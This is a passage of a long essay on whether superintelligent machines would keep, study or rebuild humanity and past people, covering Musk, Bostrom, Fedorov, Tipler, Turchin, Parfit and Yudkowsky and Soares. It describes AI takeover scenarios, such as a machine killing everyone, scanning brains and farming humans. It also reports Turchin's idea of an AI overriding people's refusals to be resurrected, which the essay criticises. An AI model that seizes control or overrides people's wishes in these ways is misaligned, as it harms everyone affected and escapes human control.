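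Mowshowitz's next objection applies to both kinds of machine. Musk compares humanity with rocks, but a mind trying to maximise something would compare humanity with everything else it could make from the same material. Patel had raised much the same point in the interview, when he said that humans may be more interesting than rocks but asked whether they are more interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk replied that many copies of one robot would be dull, but Mowshowitz points out that the AI can build robots that differ from one another.

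Musk's point that the AI would gain little extra by getting rid of us still holds in part. A curious AI does not have to study only one subject, and since each subject yields less as the AI learns more about it, a sensible researcher with a galaxy to work in would study many. Patel allowed for this when he imagined the AI keeping humans on Earth while a million varieties of robot got star systems of their own. Humanity could remain one subject among millions, provided the AI could not learn more by using the Earth in some other way. That condition becomes harder to meet as the AI's model of human beings improves.

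Life could also be unpleasant for people an AI kept because it found them interesting. Mowshowitz asks whether people would enjoy living in a world that an AI had optimised to make humanity as interesting to it as possible. Historians have learned a great deal from plagues and revolutions, so an AI that wanted to understand human societies might want to observe more of them. In Huxiu's rendering of the October interview, Isaacson asked whether staying rich in information was a survival strategy for a civilisation, and Musk agreed that one could put it that way. Under such an arrangement, the AI might lose interest in a peaceful and contented humanity.

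### Rerunning history to learn about others

An AI with no interest in human history for its own sake may still need it to answer a question. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulated people to improve its understanding of human psychology and sociology. It puts them in various situations, studies their reactions, and deletes them once they are no longer informative, much as laboratories kill rats at the end of an experiment. Bostrom calls such mistreatment "mind crime".

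An AI surrounded by humans has a use for knowledge about them, because they might help it or switch it off. That use largely disappears once humans can no longer affect its plans, but other civilisations could give it a more lasting reason to study humans. A superintelligence that spreads through space might eventually meet machines built by another species. It would like to know in advance how common such machines are, what they want and whether they keep agreements, and it may have no way to observe them until they are close.

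The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn proposed in a 2012 talk, *Why Now? A Quest in Metaphysics*, that superintelligences might learn about one another by simulating the histories that give rise to them. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, has suggested that an AI might simulate the evolution of intelligent life to find out what kinds of extraterrestrials exist. This worries him because the simulated creatures might suffer. The AI in these scenarios needs no affection for humans or interest in its ancestors. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips might want to know who else is competing for the metal.

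Such a study could work like an opinion poll of civilisations that the machine cannot visit. The machine would model how intelligent species and their societies develop, vary the starting conditions, run each case until the species died out or built an AI, and record the goals of any AI that was built. Starting every run with a lifeless planet would use most of the computing to simulate microbes. It would take less computing to start most runs with a species that already has language and tools, and to estimate separately how often evolution gets that far.

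Suppose that 30% of the AIs that arise this way would cooperate with strangers. The typical error in an estimate from *n* independent runs is √(0.3 × 0.7 / *n*), which is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 runs and about 0.46 with 10,000. Each additional decimal place requires a hundred times as many runs, so at some point the machine will stop running more.

How far a machine should go in gathering information depends on what it has to decide. Suppose approaching a stranger gains the machine 100 units of whatever it wants if the stranger is cooperative and loses it 100 if not, while staying away gains nothing. If the chances are even, approaching is worth zero on average. If the machine could find out first, it would approach only cooperative strangers and average 50, so it should be willing to give up as much as 50 units to find out. If it is already 95% sure the stranger is cooperative,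 approaching without checking is worth 90 and knowing the truth would raise this to 95, so the information is worth only 5. Information has practical value only when it could change a decision. An estimate about strangers in general is also worth less than knowing whether the one the machine is about to meet is cooperative.

Running more simulations cannot correct a mistake in the underlying model. If an AI's model of how institutions decay is wrong, a million simulated empires will all repeat the error. The AI needs real cases to check the model against, and at first it may have only the civilisation that produced it. That civilisation is a biased sample for estimating how often civilisations build advanced AI, because any AI making the estimate comes from one that did. Our success in getting this far therefore shows little about the odds.

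Human history is more useful when the machine divides it into separate cases. People in the Americas and in Eurasia had almost no contact for more than ten thousand years, and both developed farming, cities, states and writing. A machine could start its model with the Americas as they were at the end of the last ice age and see whether anything like the Maya emerged. So even a researcher who cares only about aliens would want accurate records of what happened on Earth to check the model, and then many invented histories to answer the question.

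Very little of this requires an accurate reconstruction of Humphrey Beddow. The model might need data on wages, harvests and the proportion of sons who left their fathers' trades, and a reconstruction without conscious inhabitants could probably supply those. More detail would help where a few individuals make a large difference. The goals of a civilisation's first superintelligence, for example, may depend on the characters of the people who built it and on what they said to each other in particular meetings. A machine studying such outcomes would devote most of its effort to the years just before superintelligence, which are also the years that matter in Tallinn's proposal, and could reconstruct the seventeenth century only roughly. Even for the later period, it might not need to reconstruct conscious people if game theory or a coarse model of developers and their rivals predicted outcomes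 well enough.

### Data that machines could not make themselves

The need for real cases suggests a more general reason to keep what humans have left behind. A few lines of code could print every possible parish register. To print only the actual register of Myddle, the program must also specify which one it is, and this takes about as many bits as there are in the register's unpredictable detail. A superintelligence might infer some of those bits from other evidence, but it could not recover a fact once every trace of it had gone.

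A cautious machine would therefore hesitate to delete such data even if it had no current use for them. Deletion is permanent, and nobody can list all the questions that might come up in the next million years. Schmidhuber's advice to the learner applies here: "If you can store the data, do not throw it away!" This argument covers the whole archive, including the parts nobody finds interesting, but it gives only a weak reason to keep any one part. It is hard to imagine a decision that would depend on what Beddow earned in a bad winter, so the case for keeping that fact rests on storage taking almost no resources.

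Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained several generations of models, each on text produced by earlier ones. The models lost the rare cases first and later drifted away from the original human data. An account of Myddle rewritten this way would lose its odd characters before its typical farmers. Other researchers have found that the damage is much smaller if the training data still include the original data. That is a reason to keep the archive, but not to keep adding to it.

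It is much more doubtful that the argument protects living people. Until machines can scan and emulate brains, living humans are the only complete source of information about human minds, and killing them would destroy that information. Once machines can do both, they can answer new questions by running a stored population of emulated people. *Superintelligence* describes this possibility in its account of an AI takeover. If human brains contain information relevant to the AI's goals, the AI can take them apart, scan them and move the data to a safer and more efficient format. This would fully address Musk's worry about losing the information associated with humanity, even though everyone would be dead. The protection also weakens as machines become more powerful and people need it more.

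A careful experimenter might still keep some living humans to check that the emulations behaved like the originals, but a small control group would be enough. Beyond that check, a living humanity offers only its actual future. For a researcher studying how societies like ours tend to develop, that future is one more run of the experiment, and a slow one. Only a mind that wants to know what happens to these particular people, as Musk hopes Grok will, has a reason to wait for it.

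In December Musk also gave a practical reason, unrelated to information, for keeping living people. Huxiu reports him saying that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, while humans are well adapted to the Earth, so they should remain as a last safeguard in case the machines fail. That could matter a good deal to a machine that was unsure of its own reliability. But it would matter less with every century in which nothing went wrong, and a few thousand people with tools and a good library might be enough of a safeguard.

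## The argument from duty to the dead, and whether a copy would be the same person

A machine that rebuilt Humphrey Beddow out of curiosity, or to learn about alien civilisations, would be serving its own purposes. Some writers believe that somebody ought to rebuild the past for the sake of the people who lived in it. The living would owe this duty to an unremarkable cobbler as much as to Isaac Newton, so it covers people whom a machine acting out of curiosity might pass over. But unlike the other motives, the duty requires that the person who wakes up be the person who died.

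### Fedorov's common task

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Russian librarian and religious philosopher, taught that the living have a duty to raise the dead, and that all of humanity should take this up as its "common task". *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) connects his thinking with the great droughts and famines of the late nineteenth century. Fedorov wanted science to study nature as a force that kills, and he pictured the whole earth as a cemetery.

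Fedorov was a devout if unorthodox Christian whose plan relied on human beings to raise the dead. He built his philosophy on *voskreshenie*, the raising of the dead that God accomplishes through people. Dobieszewski explains that Fedorov distinguished this from *voskresenie*, a Russian word that differs by one letter and means the resurrection that God brings about for people.

Fedorov believed the soil held "the scattered particles of ancestral ashes", which the living should study and eventually put back together. This gave him an unusual objection to industrial capitalism. Marx had described how peasants lost their land and with it their livelihood. Fedorov added that they also lost contact with their dead, and so could no longer do their duty to them.

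Fedorov objected to progress because he thought each generation lives on what earlier ones built and suffered for, then looks down on them for being backward. He called this "generational egoism" and held that the truly human task was to rescue the victims of progress. He thought the inequality between the living and the dead went deeper than the inequality between rich and poor that socialists wanted to end.

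Fedorov bases the duty to the dead on kinship. In a passage from the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Quotations by Nikolay Fyodorov*, he asks every person to recognise himself as "a son of all the deceased fathers". It is unclear whether a machine could be such a son. Moravec calls the machines our children, and if they are, they might inherit our duties along with our culture. But they would act on Fedorov's duty only if they learned to accept it from the people who trained them, or if they carried it out on behalf of humans who felt it.

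### Tipler's Omega Point

Frank Tipler, whose idea of a collapsing universe Moravec took up, proposes that minds at the very end of that universe will resurrect the dead. In *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, he presents this as a falsifiable physical theory that does not rely on revelation. He assumes that thinking is a purely physical process and that the personality dies with the brain. In his 1994 book *The Physics of Immortality*, he promises a God who will "resurrect every single one of us", as quoted by Internet Infidels.

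The Omega Point is the final point into which this universe collapses. According to an article from the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technologies, intelligent beings steer the collapse so that space shrinks at different rates in different directions. This makes some parts of the sky hotter than others, and the beings can draw energy from the difference, as a steam engine does from the difference between its boiler and the air. They have more energy and can think faster as the end approaches.

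A finite time can then hold an infinite number of thoughts. Suppose the first step of a computation takes one second and each later step takes half as long as the one before. The steps take 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 seconds in total, although there is no last step. The minds in the collapse would therefore never experience an end.

With unlimited computing, they would not need any traces of the dead, because they could emulate the past by running every possible human life, including all the real ones. Their motive would be love. A review in the London Review of Books describes the Omega Point as uniting infinitely many "loving minds". Resurrection would also use only a vanishingly small share of their resources.

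In the 1996 mailing-list thread *Re: The prospect of immor(t)ality*, Crosby pointed out an awkward consequence of brute force. If the Omega Point runs every possible history, it cannot know which of them actually happened, so the people it wakes are "chimeras" rather than particular historical people. Another participant asked what a chimera would think of this on waking in a paradise designed to its liking.

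The cosmology was a guess from the start, and a review by Science Musings (1994) noted that there was no convincing evidence that the universe would collapse. Evidence that the expansion is speeding up came four years later, when astronomers found that distant exploding stars were fainter, and therefore farther away, than a slowing expansion would allow. The Omega Point requires a collapse, so it will not happen unless the acceleration reverses. Tipler has replied that future life could cancel the acceleration by annihilating enough ordinary matter, but he has persuaded few physicists.

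If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating at its present strength, space will never cool below a certain very low temperature, which sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit. A machine with a finite supply of energy could then erase only finitely many bits, even if it had endless time and simulated the dead very slowly. The IEET article recommends a "Soft Tiplerianism" that keeps the general idea without the details. But without infinite computing, machines cannot simulate every possible person, so they have to work from evidence.

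### Turchin's resurrection simulation

In *You Only Live Twice*, Alexey Turchin, who writes about life extension and the risks of AI, makes a proposal that relies on evidence and doesn't require the universe to end in a particular way. A benevolent superintelligence, or a group of humans helped by one, would do the rebuilding.

1. The AI gathers everything that bears on the past: brain scans, texts, videos, and DNA from graves, old furniture and even soil.
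2. It simulates human history from known starting conditions and steers events towards outcomes it already knows. Homer, for instance, has to write the *Iliad*.
3. Whenever somebody dies in the simulation, the AI saves the state of that person's mind.
4. It skips unbearable suffering and adds only the effects.
5. It moves the saved minds into an afterlife that at first resembles what each person's religion had promised, and there it gradually explains what has happened.

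In Myddle, the AI would steer a boy with Beddow's genes towards shoemaking and drink. If Gough's portrait was unfair, the AI would make him a worse man than Beddow was.

Turchin thinks it is more efficient to rebuild everyone than to rebuild a few. Any one life involves hundreds or thousands of other people, so an AI that simulated only one person would have to simulate parts of all the others and then throw them away. An AI rebuilding everyone could also use each piece of evidence for many people. For example, if a town had a tower, everyone who lived there knew about it.

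Turchin takes his motive from Fedorov, who saw resurrection as part of our obligation to our fathers. Turchin adds an argument for resurrecting everyone. If the AI brings back only one woman, she will be lonely and will have the same obligation to her own parents, who will have it to theirs. Repeating this step leads back through all of human history and, he says, perhaps to animals.

Some of the dead would not want to be simulated. Turchin suggests leaving an empty figure in place of anyone who had refused. But he thinks an AI probably should not take such refusals literally, because a person who refuses a benevolent AI leaves a larger share of her possible copies to hostile ones. If someone wanted to die, he would even divide her in two and switch off only the part with that wish. An AI that overruled people in this way would need a reason other than respect for them.

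Turchin also considers the objection that an AI could do more good by creating new, happy people than by rehabilitating old ones. He answers that society cares for terminally ill patients even though it would be cheaper to bring healthy children into the world. The comparison is fair only if the dead can benefit from being brought back, as patients can benefit from treatment. If the AI's copy of Beddow is a different person, then the AI has created a new person anyway, and given him a harder start in life than necessary.

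### Waking from a coma, or a copy

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, distinguishes qualitative identity, which is exact similarity, from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. His example is two white billiard balls, which can be exactly alike and still be two balls. When people ask whether they will survive something, they are asking about numerical identity. A perfect likeness of Beddow could therefore be a different person.

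In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his longer paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers discusses rebuilding the dead, which he calls "reconstructive uploading". He imagines a superintelligence working from much the same records as Moravec's machines, plus brain images. Because human minds are all built in broadly similar ways, he thinks limited records might be enough to reconstruct much of a mind. With extensive video and detailed brain images, a superintelligence might produce a nearly perfect emulation.

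Chalmers thinks such an emulation would be conscious, but that this does not settle whether it would be the same person. A perfect twin would have the same kind of experiences as you, but if someone killed you, the twin's survival would not keep you alive. If a superintelligence rebuilt Einstein from records, an optimist would say that Einstein had woken from a long coma, while a pessimist would say that this was at best a copy of him.

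The pessimist can use the example of a man named Dave. A machine scans his brain without harming it and then runs the scan, so that there are two conscious beings, one biological and one digital. Most people would say that the biological one is Dave, with a right to his house and his friends, and that the digital one is a copy. If the digital one is not Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn it into Dave.

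The optimist also applies the argument from gradual brain replacement to identity. Suppose a machine replaces 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Dave presumably survives the first month, and no later month seems different enough to kill him, so the fully digital person at the end is still Dave. The optimist then speeds the process up, from years to hours to seconds, until the machine replaces the whole brain at once. Chalmers leans towards optimism about this last case but would hesitate before trying it. He is much more confident about gradual replacement.

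Nobody can gradually replace the brain of someone who died in 1700, so the optimist's argument needs two further steps to apply to the dead. It must extend from instant replacement to replacement centuries later, and from scanning a brain to inferring what it was like. A pessimist can object much earlier in the argument, by saying that a person passes from one body to another only through the intermediate stages. Philosophers disagree even about the simpler case of a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Chalmers reports that in a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% the view that the traveller dies.

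### Parfit's claim that identity is not what matters

Derek Parfit thought that people who argue about whether the copy is the original are worrying about the wrong thing. His main argument in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* starts with people who survive a stroke or injury that disables half of their brain. If you can survive with half a brain, you could also survive if surgeons moved that half into your identical twin's body and destroyed the rest.

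Now suppose that you are one of three triplets, and the surgeons put one half of your brain into each of your brothers' bodies. Two people wake up, each with your character and what seem to be your memories. They are different people, so you cannot be both, and nothing could make you one of them rather than the other. The best description is that you are neither. But if only one operation had succeeded, you would have survived, and your relation to that person would have been the same as your relation to each of them now. Parfit argues that a double success therefore can't be a failure.

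Parfit concludes that relation R is what we should care about, whether or not it amounts to identity. Relation R consists of the links of memory, character and intention that normally connect the parts of one life. He came to hold that these links could have any cause, so a replica built from a scan, or perhaps from letters, could have them too. On this view, being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. Parfit accepted the reasoning but admits that he would find the conclusion hard to believe if he were the one facing replacement (Parfit, 1987).

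Parfit gives a second argument in *The Unimportance of Identity*. He argues that if being the same person just consists in certain physical and psychological facts, then only those facts can matter, and whether we use the word "same" is a question about language. The philosopher Mark Johnston replies that those facts may matter because they add up to a person's survival. Parfit thinks this reply treats language as more important than reality.

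Parfit compares a replica to artificial eyes, which would be as good as natural ones if they let you see equally well, because only the effect matters. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare object that causes sometimes matter a great deal. When someone says something kind, most of us want to know whether they said it out of love or to spare our feelings. A descendant who wants Beddow back may likewise care whether the man's memories came from a machine's calculations.

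### The view that a replica is someone new

Parfit also describes a case that supports the opposing view. A scanner on Earth records your body without destroying it, and a machine on Mars builds a replica. The scanner has damaged your heart, so you have a few days to live. You talk to the replica by video, and he promises to look after your family and finish your book. If you pinch yourself, he feels nothing. You would find it hard to believe that he is you, or that you are not about to die.

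The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that no replica of you would be you, because a machine that can build one replica can build two. The two would be different people, so they could not both be you, and since the machine made them in the same way, neither has the better claim. Whether a replica is you should depend only on how it is related to you, not on whether another replica exists. So even a single replica is not you. The same applies to the dead, whom a machine could rebuild any number of times.

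Those who agree with Williams usually hold that a person lasts only as long as enough of the brain does. Parfit notes that some Christians insist on burial for a similar reason, believing that after a cremation even God could make only a replica. Others think God could bring the dead back by reassembling their original matter, as a watchmaker reassembles a watch that has lain in pieces for a month. Fedorov's plan to collect the ancestors' own particles would satisfy this second group, but Turchin's simulation would not. However, Beddow's atoms have since passed through grass and sheep into other parishioners, so two villagers might need the same ones. Reassembly would also require knowing how the particles were arranged.

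### One set of letters, a thousand minds

The replica has been perfect so far, but a person rebuilt from letters would not be. In an invented case, Anne, a schoolteacher in Myddle, died in 1890 and left two hundred letters and a lock of hair from which machines can read her DNA. The machines consider every mind that someone with those genes could have developed in that place, and discard those that would not have written the letters. A thousand minds remain, and nothing favours one over another. All have her character and most of her memories, but they differ in things she never wrote down, such as whether she was secretly in love with her sister's husband.

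A thousand is a very optimistic number. Ten missing yes-or-no facts leave about a thousand candidates, and each further missing fact doubles that number. With 300 facts missing, there would be more candidates than atoms in the observable universe. But a thousand is enough to show where the theories disagree. The machines can build one candidate at random, with a one in a thousand chance of matching the real Anne, or they can build them all.

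| View | One built, and it matches | One built, and it differs | All thousand built |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is a living brain or body | Someone new | Someone new | A thousand new people |
| A person is a chain of memory and character, which cannot branch | Anne | Anne, if enough is shared | Nobody is Anne |
| A person survives as whoever continues her most closely | Anne | Anne, if close enough | The match is Anne |
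| Identity is a further fact, beyond body and mind | Unknowable | Unknowable | Unknowable |
| Parfit: relation R matters, not identity | Almost all that matters | Most of what matters | Most of what matters, a thousand times |

The verdicts in the second row depend on accepting inference from letters as a cause of memories. If only the survival of a brain counts, they are the same as in the first row. If other causes count, a candidate with one false memory can still be Anne, since living people also misremember things. But then all thousand candidates probably qualify. One woman cannot be a thousand women, so if machines built all of them to make sure of including Anne, none of them would be her.

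The third row avoids this, because the matching candidate is closer to Anne than any other. But if the machines build an imperfect Anne this year and the exact match next year, the third row implies that the first woman stops being Anne when the second wakes up, even though nothing has happened to her. Williams would reject any theory with this result.

Chalmers is undecided between the further-fact view and a deflationary one, on which nothing is left to discover once we know the facts about bodies, minds and causes. If the further-fact view is right, he does not know whether reconstruction counts as survival, and no experiment could settle it, because all thousand women would sincerely say they are Anne. If the deflationary view is right, he thinks reconstruction could come reasonably close to being as good as ordinary survival.

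Parfit would call the question "Which one is Anne?" empty. He imagines a series of cases that starts with himself and ends with a replica of Greta Garbo, with each case a little less like him than the one before. He argues that no case in the middle could be the exact point where he stops existing. The thousand candidates all lie near Anne's end of such a series, and Parfit would ask how much of her each one carries on. The matching candidate carries on slightly more than the others, partly because a random choice happened to give her the right secret.

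Turchin applies a stricter test, under which a copy is the same person only if no difference would show even when someone compared the two from the inside. The 999 other candidates therefore fail. He tries to improve the odds with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Suppose a thousand universes contain the same letters but a different real Anne in each. If the machines in every universe choose a candidate by a quantum random process, each Anne gets a thousandth of a match per universe, or one whole match in total. Every Anne then comes back somewhere, provided that these universes exist, that all thousand Annes are equally common among them, and that the machines in the other universes also make copies this way.

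Even if all this is true, the Annes mostly wake up among other people's descendants. In our universe, there is a 99.9% chance that the machines have made a woman who knows Anne's letters by heart but is wrong about part of her own life. She may be very happy, and people who loved Anne might be satisfied with her. Whether the machines have done anything for Anne depends on how closely a theory requires the copy to match her. On Parfit's view, they have done a great deal for her. If the match must be exact, there is a one in a thousand chance that they have helped her, and if Anne was a living brain, there is no chance. So anyone who wants to rebuild the past out of duty must accept either that an imperfect copy can be the same person or that identity does not matter much. Otherwise, the argument for creating new, happy people is stronger.

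### Preserving a civilisation without its members

A civilisation can survive the loss of its members much better than a person can survive the loss of their mind. Everyone who sat in Myddle's church in Gough's time is dead, but the village still exists. Parfit, who compares persons to nations, argues that a nation's existence just consists in people living together in certain ways on some territory, but that the nation is not the same thing as those people.

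Myddle lasted because its people were replaced a few at a time, and children and newcomers learned the customs from those who already had them. In a rebuilt Myddle, everyone would arrive together and take their customs from a machine's model. It would be like a new ship built to old plans, rather than an old ship repaired plank by plank. Machines that had learned from human writing without a break might have a better claim to be continuing our civilisation, even if they never simulated anyone.

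Parfit would probably regard this too as a question about words. He says one could know everything that happened when the French Socialist Party split in 1881 without deciding whether the old party had survived as one of the new ones. The remaining questions about a rebuilt Myddle are how much of its language, work, worship and quarrels would continue, and who would benefit.

For the first of these, any of the thousand Annes would be enough. Each would teach the same lessons and write the same letters, and no surviving evidence would show that the parish had the wrong schoolteacher. Machines could therefore preserve a civilisation, in the sense that interests a historian, even if everyone in it were a new person. That would satisfy Moravec's wish for our culture to continue, and it might be enough for a machine motivated by curiosity. But Fedorov's duty was to the fathers themselves, so rebuilding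 Myddle with new people would not fulfil it.

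## The case that machines would not do it

Moravec, Musk and Turchin each appeal to a different human motive, such as interest in ancestors, curiosity or love for the dead, to explain why a superintelligence would want the human past. Sceptics doubt that a machine would share these motives. Some add that a machine that did would find better things to study than us, or would refuse to replay our history because of what happened in it.

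### Learning without curiosity

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay in the book's online supplement, addresses the hope that any sufficiently intelligent mind would be curious. A trait is convergent if minds with very different goals would tend to acquire it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gathering information is convergent, because almost any goal requires knowing how the world works, but they deny that the feeling of curiosity is convergent.

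People's urge to investigate comes with pleasure in finding out, and usually with a belief that knowledge is worth having for its own sake. A machine could investigate without either, just as the chess program Stockfish beats the best human players without enjoying its wins.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine could study past cases of lucky discovery and turn them into a policy for what to investigate. One might object that nobody can calculate the value of a surprise in advance, so a curious person who pokes at an odd patch of soil for no particular reason could find buried treasure that a calculating machine would miss. They reply that the person's hunch comes from instincts about what to investigate, which evolved because following them was sometimes useful. We always want to know about a strange squawking in the bathroom, we may glance at discoloured soil, and we never wonder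 why our hand is still attached.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that digging up a patch of ground takes one unit of effort and that one patch in 500 hides something worth 1,000 units. Digging then yields two units on average, so the machine digs. If only one patch in 2,000 hides anything, digging yields half a unit, so it doesn't. The machine needs no sense of wonder to decide, and it can correct its estimate of the odds as it learns. This might even work better than human curiosity, which evolved long before science. People were long satisfied with the belief that Thor threw lightning, and students today are often bored by the mathematics that explains it.

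A machine without the feeling would also have little reason to acquire it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare acquiring it to taking a pill that makes you feel delighted whenever you open a car door. Opening car doors is useful, but the pill would not make you better at buying groceries, and you might stand in the car park opening and closing the door. Minds also tend to protect their goals, as Omohundro argued. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a machine whose only goal is to fill the universe with titanium cubes refuses to rewrite itself to seek happiness because there would be fewer cubes, even though it knows how happy it would be.

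They treat boredom in the same way. A machine that loved cheesecake and owned a billion galaxies might use up one galaxy over a million years, trying every plausible recipe once. When further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that forever. It would know that a human would find this dull, but it would not care. Such a machine might study an English parish like Myddle during the first million years if it thought this could improve its recipes, but it would not study the parish again afterwards.

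The argument about titanium cubes also implies that a machine that wants to know about human history for its own sake would keep that desire, because giving it up would mean learning less history. The cube-maker refuses happiness for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a machine that started out curious might well replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation, which is likely if it wants knowledge as a means to something else. Whether the machine stays curious therefore depends largely on what it wants to begin with. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models, like humans, may come to want some things for their own sake that were at first only useful.

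Joe Carlsmith's critique of the book's central argument, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, gives a reason to expect that machines will start out closer to us. Natural selection could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. Language models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, from the text they train on, so later training can build on them. Carlsmith still thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look very strange to us if we understood them.

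He also thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely rather than pursue grand long-term goals of their own. If they succeed, the AI's curiosity may not matter. Someone whose family came from Myddle could ask an AI with no curiosity to rebuild the parish, and it would do so because she wanted it to. Yudkowsky and Soares expect attempts to build such obedient AIs to fail, and their argument about curiosity depends partly on that expectation.

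### Better objects than humans

In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a machine that valued whatever it found fascinating could make more fascinating minds than ours out of the same material. Patel and Mowshowitz made much the same objection to Musk.

"Fascination" and "truth" sound like kind motives, which makes it hard to think clearly about where they would lead. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore consider a machine that loves symmetry. They respond in stages to an optimist who might argue that it would keep us because our left and right halves match and we make many wheels.

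1. The machine could rearrange the atoms of a human being into something far more symmetrical, and it could build factories that turn out wheels faster than we do.
2. Even if it had a peculiar idea of symmetry that ranked humans very highly, the people now alive would not be the most symmetrical humans possible. It could clone the best specimen or engineer a better one.
3. It would not let these humans wander about. The less room and food each one takes, the more of them it can have, so they would probably live in something like a farm.
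4. The farm itself would last only until the machine found a way to produce this kind of symmetry without humans.

Chickens are an example of what can happen to animals that are kept for what they produce. Farmers wanted eggs and meat, so they bred birds that laid faster and grew larger, and some modern chickens have breasts so heavy that they cannot walk. Factory farms house chickens in very unpleasant conditions because that is the cheapest way to get eggs. Some people press for better treatment because they care about chickens, and wanting eggs would not have led them to do so. Several companies are now trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed, there will be far fewer cows.

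This is why Yudkowsky and Soares think that being a superintelligence's favourite object could be horrible. If the machine likes interesting human lives, it has no reason to stop at the real Humphrey Beddow. It could give him worse debts and stranger quarrels, then make further versions from the ones it liked. After enough changes, Myddle would be about as close to the original parish as a modern meat chicken is to a wild jungle fowl.

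A machine that wanted to conserve things might still alter them. Many people who love nature would still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or the parasites that cause agony, if they could. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a machine with drives slightly like curiosity and conservation might keep a version of humanity edited to suit itself.

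*Will AI find us useful to keep around?* argues that humans would not be useful as advisers. A chess program now plays better alone than with a human partner. Some people hope that a superintelligence would value our different perspective, but the paper points out that such a system could design minds that are much more varied than ours and take less energy to run.

All of this assumes that the machine's goal describes a quality, such as symmetry or novelty, that something else could have more of. Goals can also concern particular things. A machine that wants to know what happened in the parish of Myddle would learn nothing about it by designing a more fascinating parish. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for such goals, since they direct their argument at preferences that are "not actually about us". A machine that needs real cases to check its theory of civilisations has a similar reason to want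 the actual past, though records may be enough.

Their argument is also mainly about whether living people would flourish, but a forecast that machines will preserve or reconstruct humanity could come true even if the result were horrible. A machine that bred ever more interesting Beddows would be replaying human history with variations, much as Moravec predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule out that a machine would keep records of us or occasionally run emulations of humans in a controlled setting. Their argument is therefore strong against the hope that humans will carry on as they are, but much weaker against other forms of preservation.

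### Why almost nobody might bother

Bostrom calls a civilisation posthuman when it has most of the technology that physics and the available materials allow. One of the three possibilities in his simulation argument is that virtually no posthuman civilisation runs many ancestor simulations, and he suggests several ways this could happen.

Posthumans might lose the desire to simulate past human life. Many humans would run such simulations if they had the resources, so motives would have to change a great deal, but posthumans may regard many of our desires as silly. If they wanted to watch Myddle for fun, they might realise that stimulating the brain's reward centres directly is a far more efficient way to get pleasure.

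A replay might also have negligible scientific value, which Bostrom finds fairly plausible because posthumans would be so far ahead of us intellectually. A replay is useful as research only if the researcher can't work out the result more easily. A historian today might learn a lot from watching Myddle go through a bad harvest, but a superintelligence might predict the price of bread and the number of burials with a short calculation.

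The last possibility is that posthumans might ban the practice because they had come to see creating people who suffer as wrong. Bostrom points out that moral agreement would not be enough, since each civilisation would also need a social order that could stop members who disagreed or did not care. He is also unsure that posthumans would agree, because most of us consider the existence of the human race very good and do not think that creating it would be immoral.

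Enforcement could be difficult. The authorities would have to inspect everyone's computers and distinguish a simulated village of conscious people from a detailed economic model. A colony a thousand light years away could finish its simulation long before any inspector arrived.

Reluctance among most members would not be enough either, because a single interested individual with sufficient resources could run the simulations. If each of *n* minds has an independent chance *p* of being willing and able to do so, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is 99% for a population of 10,000 minds, 37% for a million, and about one in 22,000 for ten million. A large and varied civilisation would therefore almost certainly contain somebody who wanted to replay the past.

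This calculation depends on the minds being independent. If all the powerful minds are copies of one system, or if one machine has taken control of everything, *n* is effectively one, and the chance that nobody is interested returns to 99.9999%. Bostrom observes that for almost nobody to run ancestor simulations, posthuman societies would have to lack relatively wealthy, independent individuals who have the full range of human-like desires and are free to act on them. The takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares predict would produce such a society, and the machine in charge could stop everyone else from running simulations even without a law against them.

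Bostrom needs the same thing to happen in virtually every advanced civilisation, which he says would take a strong convergence. To predict that our own successors will not rebuild Myddle, we need only assume that one uninterested machine ends up in control here. The prediction may therefore depend more on how many independent minds survive the arrival of superintelligence than on how curious a typical one is.

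Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, still sees no very strong evidence for or against any of his three possibilities. He reports that people often accept the argument and then call one possibility obviously true, but disagree about which one. He thinks many of them are overconfident.

### Replaying the suffering

Posthumans interested in the past might have a moral reason to leave it alone. On HedWeb, the philosopher David Pearce, who argues for using technology to abolish suffering, objects that people find ancestor simulations plausible only because of the name. A faithful replay of human history with conscious inhabitants would recreate Auschwitz, slavery and the burning of witches, with real victims. If computing power is as plentiful as enthusiasts expect, it would do so many times over. Pearce remarks that nobody would choose to repeat even their last toothache. In a replay,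 everyone listed in Myddle's burial register since 1541 would die again.

Such a replay would be mind crime, like the experiments on simulated people that Bostrom imagined. It could happen without affecting anything outside the machine, so people might never know about it.

It could also happen by accident. If the machines that looked for Anne, the imaginary schoolteacher, tested each candidate by simulating her in detail to see what she wrote, each candidate may have been a woman who lived in Myddle until the test ended and she was deleted. A better method might reason about many candidates together without simulating any of them, but nobody knows how detailed a model of a person can be before it becomes a person.

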